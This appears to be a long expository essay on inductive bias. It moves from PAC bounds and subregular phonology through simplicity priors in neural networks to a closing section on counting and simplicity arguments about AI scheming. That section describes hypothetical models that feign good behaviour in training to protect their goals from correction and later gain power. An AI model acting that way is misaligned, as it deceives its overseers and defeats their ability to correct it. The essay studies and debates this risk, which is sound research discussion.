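With conjunctions, the learner can be fairly confident after 280 examples, although it has seen at most about a quarter of the possible inputs. For all yes/no rules, the bound requires 14,256 examples, although only 1,024 different inputs exist. This is more than the learner needs if every input is equally likely. About 3,300 random examples are then enough, but only because they will include more than 95 per cent of the inputs. The learner has memorised the answers for those inputs and still has no basis for predicting the rest.

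The formula depends on the number of rules and ignores what they are. Any other set of 59,049 rules, including one drawn at random, would also need 280 examples. The content of the rules matters for one of the theorem's assumptions, that some rule in H fits the target perfectly. A random set of that size would almost certainly not contain the rule anyone wanted. (A weighted version of the bound replaces ln|H| with a separate cost for each rule, which extends the guarantee to preferences.)

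The other assumption, which the zebra questions broke, is that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. Suppose that inputs 1 and 2 always match in training. "Input 1 is yes" and "input 2 is yes" are both conjunctions, and both will fit any number of training examples. The guarantee holds for either rule as long as the inputs keep matching. When the inputs differ, the rules give opposite answers, and the bound does not cover these cases. A small hypothesis space avoids this problem only if it happens to leave out the unwanted rule.

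### Sound patterns in a short window

Phonologists have gone furthest in looking for a restriction that excludes the right things. Later work on the rules in *The Sound Pattern of English* showed that, powerful as they look, a finite-state machine can carry out any ordered list of them, provided that no rule applies again to its own output. In *The computational nature of phonological generalizations*, Heinz (2015) argues that the sound patterns of all known languages are therefore regular, but that this limit is far too weak. A finite-state machine could also require every word to have an even number of "s" sounds, which no known language does. This motivates the *subregular hypothesis*, which holds that sound patterns belong to certain much smaller subclasses of the regular patterns.

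The simplest of these classes is the class of *strictly local* patterns. A pattern is strictly k-local if we can check a word by sliding a window of k symbols along it and looking for forbidden sequences. *Strict Locality and Phonological Maps* (Chandlee and Heinz, 2018) uses a simplified version of Hawaiian as an example, with no consonant clusters and no consonants at the end of a word. If C is a consonant and # is the edge of a word, the forbidden sequences are CC and C#, so k is 2.

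Suppose a learner knows nothing about Hawaiian except that k is 2. There are eight possible windows: #C, #V, CC, CV, C#, VC, VV and V#. The learner notes each window it sees and forbids the rest. "Hilo" gives it #C, CV, VC and V#. "Maui" adds VV, and "aloha" adds #V. After three words it has found all six permitted windows, and it now accepts infinitely many new words and rejects any with CC or C#. These three words are a tell-tale, because any strictly 2-local language that contains them must permit all six windows and so cannot be smaller than the target.

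The fixed window is essential. L∞ and all the finite languages in Gold's example are strictly local for some k, and larger finite languages need a larger k. For example, {a, aa, aaa} is strictly 4-local because it forbids "aaaa". A learner that had to consider windows of every length would therefore face Gold's class again and could not succeed.

With k fixed and a finite set of sounds, there are only finitely many strictly local patterns, and any finite class has tell-tales, even a class of absurd patterns. Learnability in Gold's sense is therefore not a strong argument for the strictly local class. A better argument is that its learner is simple, since it only has to remember which short sequences it has heard. This becomes harder as k grows, since 30 sounds make 27,000 sequences of three but 24.3 million sequences of five.

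Hayashi and Kamigaito (2025), in *From Formal Language Theory to Statistical Learning*, show why the method does not extend to all regular patterns. For each standard subregular class, with parameters such as k fixed, a finite list of yes/no checks on a word can decide whether it belongs. But n checks can sort words into at most 2ⁿ groups. A finite-state machine that accepts only words whose length is a multiple of m has to distinguish m groups, and m has no upper limit.

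The same idea applies to processes that change sounds. A process is *input strictly local* if the output at each point depends only on the current sound and the k − 1 sounds before it. In Quechua, "p" becomes "b" after a nasal consonant, so underlying "kampa" ("yours") is pronounced "kamba". Here k is 2. A process that applied only after an even number of nasals would not be input strictly local for any k, because after a long enough row of nasals, the previous k − 1 sounds would all be nasals whether the total was odd or even.

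In Pinker and Prince's example, this restriction allows copying a word, which needs a window of one sound, but rules out reversing it, because the reversed word starts with the original's last sound, which may be any distance away. Small reversals are still possible. In Rotuman, a language of Fiji, the final consonant and vowel of a word can swap places, so that "hosa" ("flower") becomes "hoas", and a window of four sounds is enough. However, a short window does not rule out Chomsky and Halle's unnatural twin rule, which moved a consonant forward before a voiceless vowel, because that rule, like the natural one, involves only two neighbouring sounds.

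### Vowel harmony and tiers

Some patterns in real languages do not fit in a short window. In Finnish, the vowels a, o and u do not normally mix with ä, ö and y in a simple word, while e and i can appear with either set. The ending that means "in" is therefore "-ssa" after some words and "-ssä" after others. "In the papers" is "papereissa", and its final "a" has to agree with the "a" near the start. Seven sounds separate the two, including three neutral vowels, and the gap could in principle be longer.

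As Burness (2022) observes, such patterns look local once we ignore the irrelevant sounds. To check a *tier-based strictly local* pattern, we delete every sound outside a chosen set, the tier, and then slide the window along what remains. If the Finnish tier contains only a, o, u, ä, ö and y, "papereissa" becomes "aa", which is allowed, and the incorrect "papereissä" becomes "aä", which is forbidden. A window of two is enough for words of any length. The learner may have to discover which sounds belong on the tier, but a finite set of sounds has only finitely many possible tiers.

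Adding a tier does not necessarily improve a statistical model. *Information theoretic approaches to phonological structure* describes a model of Finnish based on pairs of neighbouring sounds. Adding a vowel tier made the harmonising vowels adjacent but, to the researchers' surprise, did not improve the analysis of harmony.

### How much of phonology is local

The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from P-base, a database of sound patterns. Elsner and Black, in *Sub-regular inductive biases in a phonological transformer*, cite a 2014 analysis in which 94 per cent of the processes in P-base were input strictly local. Chandlee and Heinz later checked about 5,500 patterns from over 500 languages by hand and found that over 95 per cent were. Most of these needed a window of only two or three sounds, though a few seemed to need seven or eight. The patterns that were not input strictly local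 were mainly long-distance harmony and its opposite, in which sounds must differ.

These figures are impressive for such a simple restriction, but they have limits. Chandlee and Heinz acknowledge that P-base was not designed to represent how common local and long-distance processes are across languages. They also classified processes one at a time, and could not prove that combining strictly local processes, as a language does, always gives a strictly local result.

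A process that applies to its own output can also fall outside the class. In Johore Malay, a nasal consonant makes the next vowel nasal, which makes the next sound nasal, until a consonant such as "s" stops the spread. A window on the input cannot track this spread, so Chandlee and Heinz use a second class whose window slides over the output instead. Each new class lets the theory cover more of the patterns found in languages, but it also permits more patterns that may not exist.

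### First and last sounds

A high share of local patterns shows that the restriction rarely excludes real ones. We also need to know whether it excludes the unreal patterns it should. Heinz's best example starts from Samala, a language of California, in which a word cannot contain both "s" and "ʃ" (the English "sh" sound). "ʃtojonowonowaʃ" ("it stood upright") is a word, but "stojonowonowaʃ" could not be. A hypothetical language might require only the first and last sounds of a word to agree in this way. It would allow "soʃokos", despite the "ʃ" in the middle, and forbid "soskoʃ". No known language has such a rule.

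The two rules forbid the same pairs of sounds and differ only in the positions they apply to. Yet the simple subregular classes include the Samala rule and exclude the first-and-last rule. If two words permitted by a strictly k-local pattern share a middle part at least k − 1 sounds long, the words formed by swapping their endings must also be permitted. Take two words with the same middle, at least that long, where one word starts and ends with "s" and the other starts and ends with "ʃ". The first-and-last rule permits both. After the swap, one word starts with "s" and ends with "ʃ", which the rule forbids, so the rule cannot be strictly local for any k.

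A tier does not help, because it would have to include "s" and "ʃ" for the rule to apply to them. The middle of the word can then contain any number of "s" sounds, which again puts the first and last sounds too far apart on the tier. In Samala the sounds in the middle have to agree too, so checking each neighbouring pair on the tier is enough.

Hung, Quoc and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Foundation for the Subregular Hierarchy*, describe the same boundary in terms of information. They prove that, under a suitable formal definition, strictly local languages are exactly those that a stationary Markov source can produce, meaning a random process in which the probability of each sound depends only on the last few. In such a language, an early sound gives no further information about a distant later one once we know the sounds in between. The first-and-last rule breaks this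 condition, because the first sound still limits the last one even when we know everything in the middle. Statistics from real languages also distinguished ordinary English sound sequences from vowel harmony in Finnish, Turkish and Hungarian.

Hung and colleagues say that this explains why the first-and-last rule is unlearnable. But the same reasoning seems to imply that Finnish harmony is unlearnable too, since it can reach across any number of neutral vowels and so has no source of this kind either. Finnish children do learn it. The result defines "local" clearly, but it does not explain why people can learn one non-local rule and apparently not the other.

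### Learning or history

Heinz explains this by how people learn. If children generalise by keeping track of short sequences, perhaps on a tier, they will never learn the first-and-last rule, and no language will have it. Chandlee and Heinz describe a learner of this kind for sound processes. It treats any two beginnings of a word as equivalent if their last k − 1 sounds match, so it can learn only strictly local processes, even from data that would fit a more complicated one. Lambert, Rawski and Heinz (2021), in *Typology emerges from simplicity in representations and learning*, derive several of the subregular classes by asking which patterns a learner can acquire without excessive time or memory.

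On the rival view, people could learn many kinds of sound patterns, and the ones we find are those that sound change tends to produce. Most sound changes start with the way people pronounce or hear neighbouring sounds, so most of the resulting rules would be local whatever children could learn. The P-base figures would then be weak evidence about the hypothesis space.

The first-and-last rule is a useful test because sound change could plausibly produce it. Heinz credits the linguist Alan Yu with suggesting that a language like Samala could lose agreement in the middle of words, where people hear these sounds less accurately, and keep it at the edges. If sound change alone determined which patterns exist, we might expect to find such a language somewhere. But nobody knows how often the necessary changes would occur, so the absence of such a language is only modest evidence for a limit on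 learning.

Elsner and Black, who also trained transformers on subregular patterns, accept the historical explanation for some unnatural rules but find it less convincing for locality. They note that rules affecting odd groups of sounds are rare, but exceptions to locality seem to be much harder to find. In experiments with invented languages, people also tend to assume that a process applies as locally as possible. Historical change can also leave children to choose between rules. Suppose a language with vowel harmony has only single consonants between vowels, and then some vowels disappear and leave clusters. Children could conclude that harmony crosses any number of consonants, or only one. Languages of the first kind exist, but none of the second kind are known.

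This evidence favours a bias towards local patterns, but the bias need not be a restriction. A learner that could represent only strictly local processes could not learn Finnish harmony without a second method. Elsner and Black describe a proposal by Caleb Belth in which the learner first looks for a strictly local rule and turns to tiers only if that rule has too many exceptions. This learner has to decide in advance which class to try next, for example whether a tier with a window of two is simpler than a window of three without a tier. Elsner and Black would rather let the learner consider all these rules at once and weigh its preference for local ones against how well each rule fits the data.

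## The case for an expressive formalism with preferences among hypotheses

Some linguists think a formalism should not exclude anything. Carl Pollard and Ivan Sag developed head-driven phrase structure grammar (HPSG), in which a grammar is a set of constraints and a sentence is grammatical if its structure satisfies all of them. In *The Nature of Constraint-Based Grammar*, Pollard (1996) argued that linguists should write these constraints in an expressive language, such as first-order logic or even plain English. The constraints, rather than the language they are written in, would then exclude the impossible sentences.

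Pollard took physics as a model. A theory of the solar system consists of equations whose solutions are the motions it predicts. The same mathematics could express any number of false theories, but no physicist sees this as a defect. Pollard imagined an editor rejecting Einstein's paper on general relativity because its formalism was too permissive: "Why, you could have written down ANY set of differential equations!"

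By the same reasoning, a linguist who thinks that no language forms words by reversing them should say so in the theory, and does not need a notation that cannot express reversal. Pollard (2004), in *HPSG and GPSG*, explained that a universal constraint can be stated this way by writing the grammar of every language so that the constraint follows from it. If linguists already knew which constraints were universal, they could build them into the formalism. Pollard thought that anyone who adopts a restrictive formalism is pretending to have this knowledge or, more politely, "positing a strong empirical hypothesis".

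A formalism can be so expressive that no general procedure can determine whether a given structure satisfies a grammar. In 1996 Pollard required that linguists be able to determine this, and said that it was always possible for finite structures and finitely many constraints. By 2004 he was citing a theorem by Stephan Kepser, which shows that no general procedure exists for grammars written in RSRL, a logic that provided a formal foundation for HPSG. Individual RSRL grammars may still be easy to check.

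The comparison with physics also leaves out the problem of learning. Physicists can test their equations for decades, whereas a child has to settle on a grammar within a few years. Chomsky wanted a narrower class of grammars partly to explain how children manage this. Pollard replied that he saw no reason why a language from a small set should be easier to learn than one from a large set. In his view, a small set would help only if it were finite and the child knew in advance which languages were in it.

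### Is a smaller set easier to learn?

Pollard is right that the learner has to know the options. The number of examples needed depends on which rules the learner considers. In the ten-input example, if the true rule is always one of the 59,049 conjunctions but the learner considers all 2¹⁰²⁴ rules and picks any that fits, the small number of possible true rules does not reduce the number of examples it needs.

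However, the set does not have to be finite. Removing the single language L∞ from Gold's one-letter class makes the class learnable, although infinitely many languages remain.

The relevant measure for learning from random examples is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs on which the rules in a hypothesis space can produce every possible combination of answers. Sterkenburg builds on the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, according to which a space of yes/no rules is "probably approximately correct" learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

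For example, there are infinitely many rules of the form "yes if the temperature is at least t". Any single temperature can get either answer, but no such rule answers yes for a lower temperature and no for a higher one. The VC dimension is therefore 1, and these rules are easy to learn. The rules "yes if sin(αx) is positive" also have one adjustable number, α. But for every size, there is a set of inputs on which these rules can produce every combination of answers, so their VC dimension is infinite and they are not learnable in this sense.

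A restriction can therefore help a great deal if the learner has it from the start, as in the ten-input example. The disagreement is about whether children have such knowledge. Pollard knew of no reason to assume that they do, while Chomsky's programme aimed to describe it. The theorems cannot settle this, but a learner can get most of the benefit of a restriction without excluding any rules.

### A weight for every rule

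Suppose that, before seeing any data, a designer gives every rule h a weight P(h), and that the weights add up to at most 1. The learner uses the rule with the largest weight among those that fit all its examples. If the true rule is h, a sufficient number of examples is

m ≥ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

This is the bound for a finite class with ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln|H|, and the proof is almost the same. The true rule h always fits the data, so the learner never chooses a rule with a smaller weight. Because the weights add up to at most 1, at most 1/P(h) rules can have a weight at least as large as P(h). The learner can only choose among these rules, so 1/P(h) replaces the number of rules in the proof, and the hypothesis space can be infinite.

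The weights, usually called a prior, look like probabilities but do not have to be accurate. Poor weights make the guarantee weaker, but McAllester, who proved early results of this kind, notes that it holds whether or not the prior is true.

The table applies the bound to rules with ten inputs, again with ε and δ at 0.05. The second row divides half the weight evenly among the conjunctions and the other half among all rules. The third row gives each of those groups a third of the weight and divides the remaining third among the roughly 3.5 billion pairs of conjunctions joined by "or".

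| How the weight is shared | Examples if the truth is a conjunction | If it is two conjunctions joined by "or" | If it is any other rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conjunctions only | 280 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Half to conjunctions, half to all rules | 294 | 14,270 | 14,270 |
| A third each to conjunctions, pairs and all rules | 302 | 522 | 14,278 |
| Evenly among all rules | 14,256 | 14,256 | 14,256 |

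If the true rule is a conjunction, the half-and-half learner needs only 14 more examples than the restricted one, even though it excludes no rules. It does less well on other rules. For example, "exactly one of the first two inputs is yes" is a pair of conjunctions, "the first is yes and the second is no, or the first is no and the second is yes". Unlike the restricted learner, the half-and-half learner can represent this rule, but its guarantee requires 14,270 examples, when only 1,024 different inputs exist. Putting a third of the weight on pairs of conjunctions reduces this to 522 and adds only eight examples to the requirement for conjunctions.

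The rules in the last column remain available, but the learner is not guaranteed to find them until it has seen nearly every input. For these rules, a strong preference is in practice almost the same as a restriction.

### Short descriptions and short programs

The designer can choose the weights by description length. Suppose that each rule h has a description of L(h) bits, and that no description is the beginning of another. The designer can then set P(h) to 2^(−L(h)), and the weights will add up to at most 1. Each extra bit halves a rule's weight and, at these settings, adds about 14 to the number of examples needed.

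The principle of *minimum description length* is to choose the rule with the shortest description. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, presents this as a formal justification of Occam's razor, the traditional advice to prefer simpler explanations.

With noisy data, there may be no short rule that fits every example. Wilson gives a form of the bound for this case. With n training examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

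error on new cases ≤ error on training examples + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A learner can choose the rule with the smallest total on the right, accepting some mistakes in exchange for a simpler rule. With 1,000 examples and δ at 0.05, the second term is about 0.07 for a ten-bit rule and 0.19 for a 100-bit rule. The longer rule therefore has the smaller total only if its training error is at least 12 percentage points lower.

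In 1964 Ray Solomonoff applied this idea to a hypothesis space that contains every computer program. Each hypothesis has a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. The space includes everything a computer can do, but hypotheses with short programs still have good guarantees.

No program can calculate K in general. However, any compressed version of a hypothesis sets an upper limit on K, so researchers can use the size of a compressed file instead. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues, who guaranteed, with at least 95 per cent probability, that an image classifier with millions of parameters would have an error rate of no more than 16.6 per cent on a task with ten categories. Random guessing would be wrong 90 per cent of the time on this task.

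### Why flexible networks can still generalise

Wilson uses these bounds to argue for what he calls *soft inductive biases*, which keep the hypothesis space flexible but add a preference for simple solutions. In one test he fitted three polynomials to data from three functions of varying complexity: a quadratic, an ordinary polynomial of degree 15, and a polynomial of degree 15 with penalties that grow with the degree of each term. The quadratic is too rigid to follow a complicated curve, and the ordinary degree-15 polynomial is too flexible when there are few data points. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as both for every function and every amount of data.

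With similar penalties, a polynomial of degree 150 gave a reasonable curve when the data had a pattern, but could also fit pure noise perfectly. Neural networks can also do both. In a 2017 paper, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with random labels. The networks fitted these labels, while networks of the same kind generalised well from the true labels. Their hypothesis space therefore includes rules that memorise the training data. A guarantee based on the size or VC dimension of the whole space is the same for both sets of labels, so it cannot explain why the networks generalise well from the true ones.

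The weighted bound does distinguish random labels from labels that follow a pattern. Random yes/no labels are almost impossible to compress, so a rule that reproduces n of them needs a description of about n bits. The second term of the bound is then at least √(ln 2 / 2), or about 0.59, so the bound cannot guarantee an error below the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. If the true labels follow a pattern, a much shorter rule can fit them, and the second term can be small.

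This explains how a flexible network could generalise, if it tends to find the short rules. Wilson cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who repeatedly chose a network's weights at random until a set fitted the training data well. These networks generalised about as well as networks trained in the usual way. The preference for good solutions therefore seems to come largely from the network's design, because far more settings of its weights produce good solutions than poor ones.

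Wilson goes further and calls restrictions unnecessary and arguably undesirable. He cites tests in which a preference for a symmetry often worked as well as building the symmetry into the network, and much better when the data had the symmetry only approximately. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* adds a small particle physics test with and without a preference for a symmetry. Accuracy was almost the same on familiar particles, but when one type of particle was new, it was 78.4 per cent with the preference and 76.6 per cent without. This is weak evidence for the preference, since each version had only three runs, with a spread of up to two points, and the study did not test a restriction.

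### Measuring a network's bias towards simple functions

If networks generalise because they favour simple functions, weakening that bias should make them generalise worse. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tested this on functions with seven yes/no inputs. These inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network had ten layers of 40 units, enough to represent all of these functions.

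Mingard and colleagues measured the bias before any training by setting the network's weights at random 100 million times and recording which function it computed each time. They wrote each function as a string of its 128 answers and estimated its complexity from how well the string compressed. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones. For a network with ordinary starting weights, each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability, much as in Solomonoff's prior.

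The strength of this bias matters because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function also halves with each bit, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With a weaker bias, complex functions dominate.

Increasing the spread of the random starting weights weakens the bias in networks whose units use a function called tanh, but has little effect with ReLU, a common alternative. At the widest spread tested, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this preference was too weak to offset the growing number of complex functions.

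They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance. When the target function was simple, networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than those with the weaker bias. The gap narrowed as the target became more complex, and both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

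Mingard and colleagues also compared a preference with a restriction. They discarded every function above a chosen level of complexity and trained the learners on 100 inputs. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the data. Error was lowest when the limit exactly matched the target's complexity. As the limit rose further, the error of the learner that picked at random grew steadily, but that of the strongly biased network hardly changed. The restriction therefore greatly helped the learner without a preference, as long as the designer knew how complex the target was, while the strongly biased network generalised about as well without that knowledge.

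Wider starting weights might also harm the network in some other way. To check this, the researchers combined the bias measured before training with a calculation of how well functions of each complexity could fit the data. The combination predicted fairly accurately how complex the trained networks' functions would be, which supports the explanation based on simplicity.

The evidence from images is less direct, because the researchers had to use a different measure of complexity and could not repeat the full calculation. On handwritten digits and small photographs, more widely spread starting weights also led to more errors. The researchers also suggest that much of the recent progress in large models comes from other biases, which arise during training.

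### Simple in which language?

The three-input example showed that the length of a rule depends on the language used to describe it. A preference for short descriptions therefore helps only if the rules people want are short in the chosen language. A designer could give an absurd rule a one-bit name, and the weighted bound would then give an excellent guarantee for that rule if it were true. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann has derived a guarantee for an "anti-Occam" learner, which chooses from a small set of complex hypotheses.

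Kolmogorov complexity limits the effect of choosing one general programming language over another, but the choice stops mattering only when data are plentiful. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. That constant can be large. At an error of 0.05, a 1,000-bit translator could change the number of examples that is sufficient by nearly 14,000.

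The philosopher John Norton concludes that appeals to simplicity are indirect appeals to facts about the subject. For example, starting with low-degree polynomials when fitting a curve is good advice only if the processes being studied tend to produce such curves. Shalev-Shwartz, in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, similarly treats the choice of a hypothesis space and a preference for short descriptions as two ways to express prior knowledge. On this view, a preference among hypotheses needs the same kind of evidence as a restriction on which hypotheses are allowed.

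Sterkenburg's partial answer is that a preference can be a good bet even for someone who does not believe the truth is simple. In the ten-input example, moving from equal weights to the half-and-half scheme reduces the number of examples needed by almost 14,000 if the truth is a conjunction, and increases it by 14 if it is not. Sterkenburg also considers 100 nested hypothesis spaces, each more flexible than the last. If the best rule is in the 25th, ranking the spaces roughly halves the margin of error in the guarantee. If it is only in the last, the margin grows by about 2 per cent. The learner can also tell when the bet has failed, because it ends up with a rule from far down the ranking.

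This is a good argument for having some ranking, but not for any particular one. It applies to any ranking chosen before seeing the data, including one that puts absurd rules first. Chomsky treated his choice of notation as an empirical claim about children, and a designer who relies on a network's built-in bias makes a similar claim about the task.

Data can correct a preference, unlike a restriction, but only if the competing rules give different answers on the training examples. In the zebra experiment the rules gave the same answers, so a preference for the wrong rule was just as harmful as a restriction that excluded the right one.

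## The counting and simplicity arguments about unwanted goals

An AI model that understood its own training could prevent the training data from correcting its goal, whatever that goal was, by giving the answers its trainers reward. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. For example, a model that wanted to fill the world with paperclips might be helpful for now because its developers would otherwise change its goal.

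This makes expressive power look especially dangerous for goals. A network that can represent one long-term goal can presumably represent many others, and almost any of them could lead to the same good behaviour in training. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between them. Carlsmith estimates about a 25 per cent chance that the usual training methods would produce a schemer, if the resulting model pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than a human.

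### From many goals to a likely schemer

Suppose that training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within an episode, the period over which training scores its behaviour. Carlsmith sets out the counting argument roughly as follows:

1. A model that is not scheming needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward. It could value gold coins in the episode, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself.
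2. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, such as making as many paperclips, as many staples or as much happiness as possible over all time.
3. In this sense, more of the possible models that get high reward are schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

The second premise assumes that scheming works. This requires that good behaviour during training protects the model's goal from being changed, and that the model has a reasonable chance of gaining power later. Carlsmith is unsure about both, and if either is false, far fewer goals give a model a reason to scheme.

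The step from the third claim to the fourth is also doubtful. Carlsmith's strict counting argument justifies it by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any of the models that get high reward. He does not rely on this argument, because schemers differ from other models in ways that could affect training. Similarly, if a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of each is a poor guide to where he eats.

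Even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber other goals, the ratio might not matter much. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training, a small adjustment to the network's weights, can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run may have over a million. This works only if the steps favour non-schemers. If both kinds of model get the same reward and nothing else in training favours either, the ratio won't change, even over a million steps.

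Carlsmith prefers what he calls the hazy counting argument. It holds that a model could seemingly become a schemer in many ways and still get high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids it. The number of goals still matters. A model could also play along with training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but this depends on one peculiar goal, so Carlsmith would not take it seriously without further evidence. He admits that the hazy argument is "unprincipled and informal".

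### The same argument about memorising

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply this reasoning to whether trained networks generalise, which we know they often do. To generalise, a network must compute a fairly specific function, whereas a network that only memorises its training data can output anything on new inputs. There are therefore far more ways to memorise than to generalise, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce a network that memorises.

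One example used against the counting argument is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 2.75 × 10⁴³⁰'⁰⁹⁶'⁵⁶¹ functions fit the training data. Only about one in 10¹⁸⁵'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of them gets even half of the other problems right. Yet real networks learn to add numbers they have not seen. Wider networks, which can represent more functions, usually generalise better than narrow ones, although the counting argument implies the opposite.

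Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that neural networks can represent many functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. The researchers rewarded networks for fitting the training data and also for failing on other examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoided such solutions. In one case it reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new data, although some nearby solutions in the space of possible weights scored below 53 per cent, where chance was 50.

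Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour any of them. The results depend on how we divide up the possibilities, as in Bertrand's paradox, which they mention. Suppose we draw a random straight line across a circle, from edge to edge, and want the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The probability is 1/3 if we join two random points on the edge, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. In the same way, a "random goal" is undefined until we specify how training produces goals.

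Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right things to count. The counting argument seems to treat a model as having a slot that holds a goal and separate machinery that pursues whatever is in the slot. They expect a trained network to be more like a collection of habits for different situations, with "goal" as our summary of its behaviour. Even an explicit objective may not have the expected effect. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier trained on past cases rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, they expect the system to find ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, but they don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

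Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do explain some behaviour. People buy tickets to New York because they want to go there, and a capable AI system could plan in the same way. His estimate also applies only to models that pursue goals coherently. The objection about habits therefore bears mainly on how likely such models are, and less on which goals they would have.

He replied to the parody that, before seeing any evidence, it would have been reasonable to take memorising seriously. Suppose Bob's city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know only that he ate out on Saturday. A Chinese restaurant is a sensible guess. We then learn that he played golf last week, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. This should not change our guess about Saturday much, because we can infer little about his taste in food from his taste for golf.

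Similarly, the success of neural networks at addition is evidence against scheming only if whatever makes them generalise also makes scheming less likely, which is not obvious. A network that memorises does well on familiar cases and badly on new ones because it never learned the pattern, whereas a schemer has learned the pattern and pursues the same goal throughout. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The parody alone cannot justify a figure that low, but it shows that counting functions can give a badly wrong prediction.

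### Functions, programs or weights

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has made counting arguments himself, objected that the parody wrongly counts functions. Many different programs can compute the same function, and he said his own arguments had never been about functions.

He used the example of points on a straight line. Only one function is the line, while a learner that memorises the points can give any answers elsewhere. But suppose we count programs of exactly 100 bits instead of functions. If a program for the line needs 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, because the program ignores them. A program that memorises the points might need 60 bits to store them and use the other 40 to set its answers elsewhere.

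| What we count | The line | Memorised points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functions | 1 | about 2⁴⁰ |
| Programs of 100 bits | 2⁸⁰ | 2⁴⁰ |

Far more functions memorise the data than give the line, but about a trillion times as many programs give the line as memorise the data. Counting programs is the reasoning behind Solomonoff's prior, and it correctly predicts that a learner will find the line. The parody therefore does not refute a counting argument about programs.

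Belrose answered that the published arguments read most naturally as claims about functions. She also objected that training adjusts the weights of a network of fixed size rather than searching through programs of different lengths. She argued that a count should therefore be over settings of the weights, and that nobody had produced one for scheming. Hubinger agreed that such a count would be the right kind of argument, but said it was hard to connect facts about weights to something as high-level as deception.

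In a comment on Belrose and Pope's post, Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same point. In his example, the counting argument is that goals like "the goal is aardvarks" and "the goal is abacuses" far outnumber "the goal is helpfulness". The simplicity argument is that "the goal is", followed by whatever happens to come next, is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness".

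We can extend the 100-bit example by supposing that the intended goal takes *g* bits to specify. A schemer's goal can be nearly anything, but the schemer needs *s* extra bits for reasoning about when to behave well and when to stop. If the rest of the program is the same, there are 2^(100−g) helpful programs for every 2^(100−s) schemers, so schemers outnumber helpful programs by 2^(g−s) to 1. If *g* is 30 and *s* is 20, there are 1,024 schemers for each helpful program, and swapping the two values reverses the ratio. Byrnes thinks that a powerful model will need to be good at planning anyway, which would make *s* smaller.

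The strict argument therefore fails if it counts functions. Counting programs or weights is reasonable, but we cannot draw a conclusion from it without estimates of quantities like *g* and *s*. The hazy argument is still a reason not to dismiss scheming while we know so little about how training leads to one goal rather than another. It does not support any particular probability, and Carlsmith does not derive his 25 per cent from a count.

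### Is an unwanted goal simpler?

According to the simplicity argument, *g* is large. The goal designers intend may be complicated, particularly if it involves human values. A schemer can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, so if training favours simple models, it may favour schemers. In his version, Hubinger assumes that every model has the same knowledge of the world and the same method of planning, so only their goals differ in length.

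Carlsmith thinks the difference in simplicity is probably small. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and uses at most 1 per cent of them to store 10,000 or more concepts about as complex as honesty. A concept like honesty then takes about a million weights on average, or a millionth of the total. A schemer would save even less than this, because it also has to understand honesty if its trainers reward honesty. It can save only on the label that specifies which concept is its goal. A 50-bit label can pick out any of 2⁵⁰ concepts, so at one weight per bit, a schemer with the simplest possible label saves at most 50 weights out of a trillion.

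How much a 50-bit difference matters depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith finds it most plausible that a simpler goal helps by freeing weights for other tasks, in which case 50 weights hardly matter. But training might also favour short descriptions for their own sake. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, as in Solomonoff's prior, a 50-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Mingard and colleagues found a bias of roughly this strength, but in small networks that computed yes/no functions of seven inputs. We do not know whether it applies to goals in large models.

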